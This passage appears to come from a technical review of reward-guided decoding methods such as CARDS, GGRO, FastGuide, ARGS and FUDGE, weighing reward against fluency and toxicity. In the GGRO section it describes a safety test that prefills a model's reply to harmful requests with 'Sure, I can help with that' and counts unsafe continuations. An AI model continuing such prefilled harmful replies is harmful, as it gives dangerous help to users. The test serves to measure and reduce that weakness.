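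This partly avoids the problem of rating unfinished text, because each rating usually comes at the end of a phrase. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ratings at these boundaries picked the better of two answers almost as accurately as ratings of the full answers. They also correlated more closely with the final reward than ratings of fixed-length segments did.

Rejection also limits drift from the base model. If a fraction A of proposed segments passes, no segment can become more than 1/A times as likely as under the base model, so the divergence is at most log(1/A) per segment. CARDS generated about 833 tokens for each 128-token Llama answer and called the reward model 39 times. If rejected and accepted segments were about equally long, each answer had roughly six segments with 6.5 attempts each, which limits the divergence to about 11 nats for the whole answer. Guidance that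 allowed 0.5 nats of divergence at each of the 128 tokens would have a limit of 64 nats.

CARDS also saves computation. In the same test, ARGS needed 5,120 reward-model calls per answer, and CARDS took about a third as long.

CARDS also scored better than ARGS on quality. With Llama, its average reward was 8.30 against 7.85. The similarity in meaning between prompt and answer was 0.856 for CARDS, 0.831 for ARGS and 0.872 without guidance. With a Mistral model, the similarities were 0.874, 0.865 and 0.853, respectively. The same reward model guided and scored the answers, but GPT-4, scoring out of 10, also rated CARDS higher, by 0.46 points with Llama and 0.08 with Mistral.

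### Gradients at uncertain positions

CARDS can only choose among segments that the base model happens to write. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, try to produce better candidates by changing the first token of each segment. Their method, GGRO, works as follows:

1. The base model writes greedily until its entropy passes a threshold.
2. The reward model rates the segment, and its gradient estimates which replacement for the first token would raise the rating most.
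3. The decoder inserts that token and lets the base model rewrite the rest of the segment.
4. After up to eight versions, the decoder keeps the one with the highest reward.

The table compares GGRO with ARGS and CARDS, all with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. In the safety test, the model's reply to a harmful request starts with "Sure, I can help with that", and an attack succeeds if the rest of the reply is unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness out of 10.

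| Measure | Unguided | ARGS | CARDS | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 43.1% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| Helpfulness | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.41 | 8.75 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 84.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 94.3% |
| Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 44.1% | 51.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% |

The advantage was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model. The attack success rate fell to 59.4%, compared with 60.5% for CARDS and 64.8% for ARGS, and helpfulness was almost the same as with ARGS.

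Much of the benefit came from choosing among segments rather than from the gradients. Without gradients, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, about a point below the full method. The gradients mattered more for safety, where removing them raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 26% to 38%.

Lin and Zhang report no perplexity, repetition or grammar scores, so the effect on fluency is uncertain. The helpfulness score would probably fall if many answers were garbled, but it also reflects accuracy and detail. Fluency could suffer because the method chooses its inserted token from the 25 ranked highest by the gradient, not from the base model's likely tokens. When Lin and Zhang sampled from these 25 instead of taking the top one, the inserted token was often incoherent and accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 95% to 89%.

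They also varied the entropy threshold on 100 harmful prompts. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the share of inserted tokens from 16.2% to 9.7% and increased the attack success rate only from 25% to 26%. At a threshold of 2.0, the share of inserted tokens fell to 6.3%, but the attack success rate rose to 38%. Guiding about a tenth of the tokens was therefore enough in this test. However, these percentages understate the reward model's influence, because it also selected which version of every segment to keep.

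### Reusing old guidance

A decoder can also save computation by reusing guidance from an earlier step. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) tested this with diffusion language models, which can fill in several masked positions at once. A reward model's gradient guides all the masked positions together. After filling in one token, the decoder can recompute the gradient, the base model's predictions, both or neither.

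Reusing the gradient for up to eight tokens reduced quality only slightly, as long as the base model's predictions were recomputed for each token. Reusing the predictions reduced it much more, even with a newly computed gradient. Where the model was already confident, using old guidance instead of new barely changed the probabilities, which is further evidence that guidance matters less at confident steps.

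Old predictions cause errors because two tokens can each be reasonable alone but not fit together. In one example, the model has to expand "CPA" into "Certified Public Accountant". It begins correctly when it fills in several tokens at once without guidance, but fails with guidance.

Thaker and colleagues measured this by checking pairs of proposed tokens at 64 points in each answer. They counted a pair as incompatible if writing the first token reduced the second's probability by a factor of more than 2.7. Guidance raised the average number of incompatible pairs per answer from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of answers with at least one from 58% to 90%.

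FastGuide therefore reuses the gradient but updates the predictions after each token. If the updated top probability is below 0.5, it leaves that position for later. On one benchmark, this reduced the time per answer from 22.9 to 6.2 seconds, while the average reward fell from 5.42 to 4.70. A simpler method that reused both the gradient and the predictions took 5.8 seconds and got a reward of 2.32.

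Ordinary left-to-right decoders update the base model's predictions after every token, so they avoid this kind of mismatch. They also have less guidance to reuse, because a typical scorer rates only candidates for the next position.

### When the base model is confidently wrong

The main objection to gating is that a model can be confident and wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that language models sometimes state falsehoods with high certainty even when they know the right answer, and that existing remedies do little about these errors. *HACK* (2025) studies these errors separately from those caused by missing knowledge. A gate stays shut when the model is confident, so a scorer that would have caught such an error has no effect.

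Repetition creates the same problem for fluency. In a loop such as GPT-2's "The feeling!", the base model assigns such a high probability to the next word that the usual gates would all stay shut, and they become less likely to open as the loop continues. A gated decoder therefore needs a separate safeguard against loops, such as a repetition penalty applied at every step.

We don't know how often confident errors matter in practice. Fei and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 missed up to a fifth of the alignment-related positions, and the lower thresholds they used would miss more. Nudging still performed about as well as the large aligned models, so many of the missed positions probably made little difference. GGRO's results also improved little when the gate opened more often, but even its lowest threshold left the most confident steps unguided.

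Gates can also turn on guidance at steps that don't need it. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) points out that entropy can be high at unimportant words such as "the" and "it", where the model is uncertain only about sentence structure. Guidance at these steps wastes computation and risks scorer errors.

Rating whole segments partly addresses confident errors, because the reward model's rating also covers the tokens that the base model wrote with confidence. But rejecting a segment may not remove the error. If the base model gives a wrong token a probability of 95%, a new sample starting from the same words will avoid it only about once in 20 attempts. GGRO could do better in such cases, since a different word at the start of the segment may change which later tokens the base model is confident about.

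## How much coherence do the safeguards keep at a given reward?

Moderate guidance usually reduces fluency only a little, but the loss grows steeply as the guidance gets stronger. At equal levels of control, a narrower candidate set keeps text more fluent, and a better-trained scorer seems to help at least as much. No study appears to have tested caps, position-based schedules or gates in this way on ordinary left-to-right text.

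### Why the reward has to be equal

Almost any safeguard that weakens guidance makes text more fluent, but so does lowering the guidance weight. A safeguard is therefore only worth having if it keeps text more fluent than a lower weight would at the same reward. Testing this fairly requires running the decoder at several weights, with and without the safeguard, and comparing fluency at equal reward.

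In the film example, the average rating of the chosen token can stand in for reward:

| Decoder | w | Average rating | Chance of "!!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tokens | 1 | 0.83 | 3.2% |
| Four most likely tokens | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Four most likely tokens | 1.75 | 0.83 | 0 |

At w = 1, the four-token decoder avoids "!!!" but gets a lower rating, so it steers less. Raising its weight to 1.75 makes the ratings equal, and it still never produces "!!!". In this example, then, restricting the candidate set keeps the text more coherent at the same rating.

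The comparison is still slightly biased against the safeguard, because the scorer mistakenly gives "!!!" a 4. That error accounts for 0.13 of the six-token decoder's 0.83. If the correct score were 0, the decoder's true average would be 0.71, and the four-token decoder would match it at a weight of only about 1.1. A separate judge should therefore measure the reward, because the scorer that guided the text will also count its own errors as reward.

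If one method has both higher reward and better fluency than another at the settings compared, there is no need to match rewards.

### ARGS on a tuned LLaMA model

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B after training the model on the preferred answers in a set of human comparisons. Coherence is again the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the answer.

| Method | Reward | Coherence | Diversity |
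|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.544 | 0.619 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.551 | 0.783 |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 0.542 | 0.813 |
| Contrastive search | 5.25 | 0.470 | 0.824 |
| ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.526 | 0.670 |
| ARGS, sampled | 6.56 | 0.525 | 0.772 |

Greedy ARGS scored 1.14 points higher on reward than ordinary greedy decoding and 0.018 lower on coherence. That drop is small compared with the 0.074 drop from greedy decoding to contrastive search, an unguided method that discourages repetition.

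The sampled version of ARGS has a lower reward than the greedy version, so their coherence scores aren't directly comparable. If coherence falls in a straight line between the two greedy results, greedy decoding would have a coherence of about 0.531 at the sampled version's reward of 6.56. That is only about 0.006 above the sampled version's 0.525, but the estimate is rough because it rests on just two points.

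Guidance can raise coherence as well as reward. On the original LLaMA-7B, without the extra training, greedy ARGS raised reward from 3.98 to 5.03 and coherence from 0.426 to 0.456.

Raising the weight further eventually lowered both reward and coherence, despite the candidate limit. Past the peak in reward, the text is less coherent than text with the same reward at a lower weight. A comparison at equal reward should therefore use the weights below the peak.

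In the ARGS experiments, the closest comparison at equal reward is with reinforcement learning rather than with another safeguard. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, ARGS had a reward of 5.98 and a coherence of 0.390, while training with reinforcement learning on the same reward model gave a reward of 5.88 and a coherence of 0.264. ARGS also had higher diversity, at 0.322 against 0.247. The comparison covers only one setting per method, so a gentler training run might have kept more coherence.

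All of these rewards come from the reward model that guided the text. As a separate check, Khanov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare answers to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64% of the time against greedy decoding, but only 54% against top-k sampling. Because these figures include ties, ARGS could have lost to top-k sampling more often than it won.

### What the coherence scores miss

Similarity to the prompt is a poor measure of how well an answer reads. In one published ARGS sample, a person asks which materials to look for in a winter glove. The answer recommends leather and never strays from the subject, but seven sentences in a row begin with "They are also", and it calls the gloves durable three times.

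*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measures coherence inside the answer instead. For an answer of m sentences, it averages the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the next:

coherence = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ cos(θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the angle between the lists of numbers that represent sentences i and i + 1. This measure can detect sudden changes of subject that a comparison with the prompt might miss. But an answer that repeats one sentence ten times gets a perfect score of 1, because each sentence is identical to the next. The paper also reports diversity, which would reveal the repetition. A score of 0.5 on one coherence measure can't be compared with 0.5 on the other.

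### FUDGE and PPLM at equal topic success

Yang and Klein varied the strength of FUDGE's guidance in their topic test. For a list of N topic words, FUDGE adds this amount to each token's score:

(λ/N) · Σ log P(word j appears later)

Here λ is roughly the number of listed words the text should contain. It also acts as the guidance weight, since doubling λ doubles the amount added. Success is again measured as the average number of related words from a second list that the guidance never used.

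| Method | Success | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.22 | 0.81 | 37.1 |
| FUDGE, λ = 2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 38.6 |
| FUDGE, λ = 4 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 |
| FUDGE, λ = 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 56.5 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 43.1 |

Going from no guidance to λ = 2 more than doubles success and adds only 1.5 points of perplexity. Going from λ = 4 to λ = 8 adds 0.17 to success, but it also adds nearly 16 points of perplexity and lowers the grammar score. Yang and Klein describe the text at λ = 8 as mostly fluent, though their politics sample at that strength has some odd repetition, including the phrase "the power, independence and independence of the federal judiciary".

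At λ = 2, FUDGE has almost the same success as PPLM and a perplexity 4.5 points lower. This comparison is much fairer than comparing PPLM with FUDGE at its default λ of 4, where FUDGE also steers harder. If the 420 texts per method were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

The result could still depend on which language model computes perplexity. The table uses GPT, which gives FUDGE at λ = 4 a lower perplexity than PPLM. When Yang and Klein used Transformer-XL instead, the order reversed, with FUDGE at 42.8 and PPLM at 38.7. Human raters gave FUDGE at λ = 4 a fluency score of 4.16 out of 5 and PPLM 4.05.

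Even if FUDGE clearly outperformed PPLM, the comparison wouldn't show which safeguard helped, because FUDGE cuts the candidate set twice, PPLM has two safeguards of its own, and the methods use different scorers.

### When perplexity falls because the text collapses

Comparing methods at equal success doesn't help if the fluency measure is wrong. Yang and Klein's simplest baseline, for example, adds a fixed number to the score of every word on the topic list at every step, whatever the text already contains. They tried six values on a fantasy topic, with 60 texts for each. Success is measured by counting words from the list that guided the text. The last column gives distinct words as a share of all words written.

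| Number added | Success | Grammar | Perplexity | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 34.5 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 34.9 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 34.7 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.47 | 14.5 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 2.32 | 0.40 | 8.4 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 2.35 | 0.41 | 7.5 | 0.01 |

At 32, the method repeated words from the list, which made its text easy to predict. The 60 texts contain about 4,800 tokens, so a share of 0.01 means roughly 50 different words among all of them. Judged by success and perplexity alone, 32 would still be the best setting by far.

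Coherence collapses between rewards of 4 and 8. Adding 4 to a word's score multiplies its odds relative to an unlisted word by 55, and adding 8 multiplies them by almost 3,000.

Yang and Klein chose a value of 4 for the main test, but the method still often produced repetitive text. Its text had a perplexity of 33.8 under GPT, better than the 37.1 for unguided text, but an average perplexity of 7,802 under Transformer-XL. That average is unstable, since the spread was almost four times as large, but it is consistent with people's low fluency ratings, which were 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE. The method also failed at steering, using 0.14 related words per text against 0.22 for the unguided model.

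The grammar score and the share of distinct words both showed the collapse immediately. A comparison at equal reward should therefore include at least one measure of repetition as well as perplexity.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding at equal toxicity

Deng and Raffel ran their method at seven weights, so we can estimate its perplexity at the toxicity each rival method reached. Toxicity is again the average of the worst score among 25 continuations. Rectification is a guided method that lowers each token's probability according to its risk of leading to toxic text. We estimated the last two columns by interpolating linearly between neighbouring weights.

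| Rival method | Its toxicity | Its perplexity | Deng and Raffel, 20 candidates | Deng and Raffel, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 0.242 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 17.0 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 32.4 | 12.8 | 17.4 |
| Rectification | 0.180 | 25.1 | 13.1 | 17.7 |

At the same toxicity, text from Deng and Raffel's method has about half the perplexity of text from DExperts, or less. Much of this gap probably comes from a difference in sampling rules, since DExperts used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. Guidance raised DExperts' perplexity by about 27% compared with unguided text sampled the same way.

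For Deng and Raffel's method, the closest available baseline is the lowest weight tested. Raising the weight from there until toxicity matched DExperts' increased perplexity by only 2% with 20 candidates and 3% with 50. The full increase is somewhat larger, because the lowest weight had already removed a good deal of toxicity. Their method still looks more efficient than DExperts, but by much less than in a comparison of raw perplexities.

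*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* later reran DExperts at several strengths and compared it with a new, faster version of Deng and Raffel's method, limiting both to 20 candidates. The new version had the better balance of toxicity and perplexity on 1,000 prompts. Because both methods had the same limit, the advantage must come from the guidance itself. The paper attributes it to training the scorer to predict ratings, whereas the scorers in DExperts learn to predict text.

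A tight candidate limit can also make some levels of control unreachable. When steering positive prompts toward negative continuations, DExperts left 36% of continuations positive. With 20 candidates, Deng and Raffel's method left 45% positive at the highest weight they tried. With 50 candidates, it reached 36% at a perplexity of 26, compared with 46 for DExperts.

With larger base models, too, each further reduction in toxicity comes with a larger increase in perplexity. With LLaMA 65B and 20 candidates, a weight of 200 gave a toxicity of 0.197 and a perplexity of 14.6, compared with 0.337 and 10.4 for the unguided model. Raising the weight to 500 lowered toxicity only to 0.133 but nearly doubled perplexity to 28.6. Text from the 65B model had lower perplexity than text from the 7B model at every weight, but strong guidance raised perplexity by about the same amount in both.

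These GPT-2 and early LLaMA results are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still among the few that cover enough guidance weights to compare fluency at the same level of control.

### Narrower sets and better scorers

The same low-rank study compared three scorers for steering GPT-2 Large, each with 20 and with 40 candidates. Deng and Raffel's original scorer reads each candidate separately, while the other two rate all candidates in a single run. The distilled scorer learned to imitate the original's ratings, and the label-trained scorer learned directly from people's toxicity labels.

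At a weight of 200, all six combinations reach nearly the same toxicity, so we can compare their fluency directly. MAUVE here measures how closely the guided text resembles unguided text, with 1 as the closest match.

| Scorer | Candidates | Toxicity | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 0.115 | 15.0 | 0.84 |
| Original | 40 | 0.114 | 20.7 | 0.80 |
| Distilled | 20 | 0.117 | 15.8 | 0.88 |
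| Distilled | 40 | 0.112 | 21.3 | 0.86 |
| Label-trained | 20 | 0.113 | 25.3 | 0.82 |
| Label-trained | 40 | 0.111 | 39.5 | 0.77 |

The narrower set does better with every scorer and on both measures. MAUVE is the stronger evidence, because a narrower set lowers perplexity even without guidance. At the lowest weight, MAUVE was 0.96 or 0.97 for all six combinations, so the size of the set hardly affects it when guidance is weak, and the gap in MAUVE at a weight of 200 must come mostly from the guidance. At a weight of 300, that gap widened to between 0.07 and 0.11.

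The choice of scorer affects coherence at least as much as the number of candidates does. With 20 candidates, replacing the label-trained scorer with the distilled one lowers perplexity by 9.5 points and raises MAUVE by 0.06. With the distilled scorer, cutting the candidates from 40 to 20 lowers perplexity by 5.5 points and raises MAUVE by 0.02.

A narrow candidate set seems to help most when the scorer is poor. At the lowest weight, going from 20 to 40 candidates raises perplexity by about 26% with every scorer. At a weight of 200, it raises perplexity by 35% with the distilled scorer, 38% with the original and 56% with the label-trained one.

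The best scorer depends on whether we measure perplexity or MAUVE. The original scorer's text has slightly lower perplexity, but the distilled scorer's text is closer to unguided text by MAUVE. Neither metric measures which text people would prefer to read.

### Training the scorer to abstain

The single-run scorers also have a safeguard built into their training. Each rating is the sum of a rating for the text so far and an adjustment for the next token:

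r(v) = r(text so far) + Δ(v)

Training data can cover only a few of the possible next tokens in any context, so the adjustments for the others could be almost anything. To prevent this, training picks a random token from the vocabulary at each position and adds a penalty of Δ² for that token. The scorer learns to make no adjustment unless the training data supports one. If every candidate's adjustment is zero, their ratings are equal and guidance leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

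Without the penalty, the distilled scorer reduced toxicity about as much, but the text had slightly higher perplexity. Also removing the separate rating for the text so far gave a similar result. The test used several weights, so it compares fluency at equal toxicity.

The penalty may have shown only a small benefit because the test used just 20 candidates, a limit that had already removed most of the rare tokens for which the scorer has little evidence. The penalty could matter more with hundreds of candidates or the whole vocabulary.

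### ARGS on newer models

ARGS has not always transferred well to newer models. In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested it on four Llama 3 models as a baseline for their own method. They tried guidance weights of 1, 2, 4 and 6 for each model and task, with both greedy selection and sampling. The table shows some of their results. The "Tuned" models were trained on example answers, and the Instruct model was also trained on human preferences.

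| Model and task | Reward, unguided | Reward, ARGS | Outcome, unguided | Outcome, ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned 1B, harmful requests | −12.42 | −8.76 | 66% harmful | 26% harmful |
| Tuned 8B, harmful requests | −8.10 | −5.41 | 14% harmful | 8% harmful |
| Instruct 1B, TruthfulQA | −4.87 | −4.87 | 0.85 diversity | 0.53 diversity |
| Instruct 1B, school mathematics | −1.44 | −4.28 | 32% correct | 20% correct |
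| Instruct 1B, competition mathematics | 6.19 | −2.33 | 27.5% correct | 7% correct |

ARGS clearly helped the tuned models avoid harmful replies, but on TruthfulQA it made the Instruct model's answers far more repetitive without making them truthful more often. The guided and unguided models happened to earn exactly the same reward, which makes this a comparison at equal reward, and both answered truthfully 72% of the time. The share of answers judged informative rose from 95% to 99% with ARGS, although with 100 questions that could be chance.

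In mathematics, guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise. Part of the problem may be that the lowest weight tried was 1, since a very small weight would have left the answers almost unchanged. Unreliable ratings of unfinished calculations are another likely cause. These tests measured accuracy rather than coherence, but a wrong step can ruin the rest of a solution much as a bad token can ruin the rest of a sentence.

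Yuan and colleagues also tested best-of-N, which generates N complete answers without guidance and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is a useful comparison because each answer is ordinary text from the base model. On TruthfulQA, best-of-32 had higher reward and diversity than ARGS for all four models. With the tuned 3-billion-parameter model, best-of-32 had a reward of −3.25 and a diversity of 0.87, while ARGS had −4.59 and 0.78. In a timing test on the 8-billion-parameter model, ARGS took 63 seconds per answer and best-of-64 took 7.

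Best-of-N sometimes did worse than ARGS. On harmful requests, the tuned 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 44% of the time with best-of-64 and 26% of the time with ARGS, even though best-of-64 had the higher reward. Methods with equal reward can therefore differ in how well they achieve the actual aim, so a good test should report both reward and success at that aim.

ARGS is also slow, which makes full comparisons harder to run. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests it on newer 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 1,000 prompts. The paper used 1,000 validation prompts to tune a faster guided method, but only 300 for ARGS because decoding took so long. A test at equal reward takes several times as long, since it needs a full run at each of several guidance weights, both with and without the safeguard.

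### Which safeguards have had a fair test

Only a few safeguards have had a test at equal reward, or at an equal level of some other form of control:

| Safeguard | Closest published test |
|---|---|
| Smaller top-k set | Equal toxicity or sentiment, for 20 candidates against 40 or 50 |
| Penalty that trains the scorer to abstain | Equal toxicity, with 20 candidates |
| Relative threshold | With and without the threshold at one weight, in contrastive decoding |
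| Weight that varies with entropy | Equal grammar scores, with success compared |
| Schedule by position | None for left-to-right text |
| Cap on the guidance | None |
| PPLM's two restraints | Both always on |
| Gating by entropy | Equal share of guided tokens, with reward compared |

None of the top-k tests includes the whole vocabulary, so the total benefit of cutting candidates is still unknown. The test of the entropy-based weight compares success at equal fluency, which is as fair as comparing fluency at equal reward.

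CARDS, which uses gating, beat ARGS on both reward and similarity to the prompt, so comparing them doesn't require matching their rewards. But CARDS also rejects poor segments, so gating may not explain its advantage. To isolate the effect of gating, an experiment would have to compare guidance at every step with guidance at uncertain steps only, using the same scorer and selection rule, and raise the gated version's guidance weight until the rewards match.
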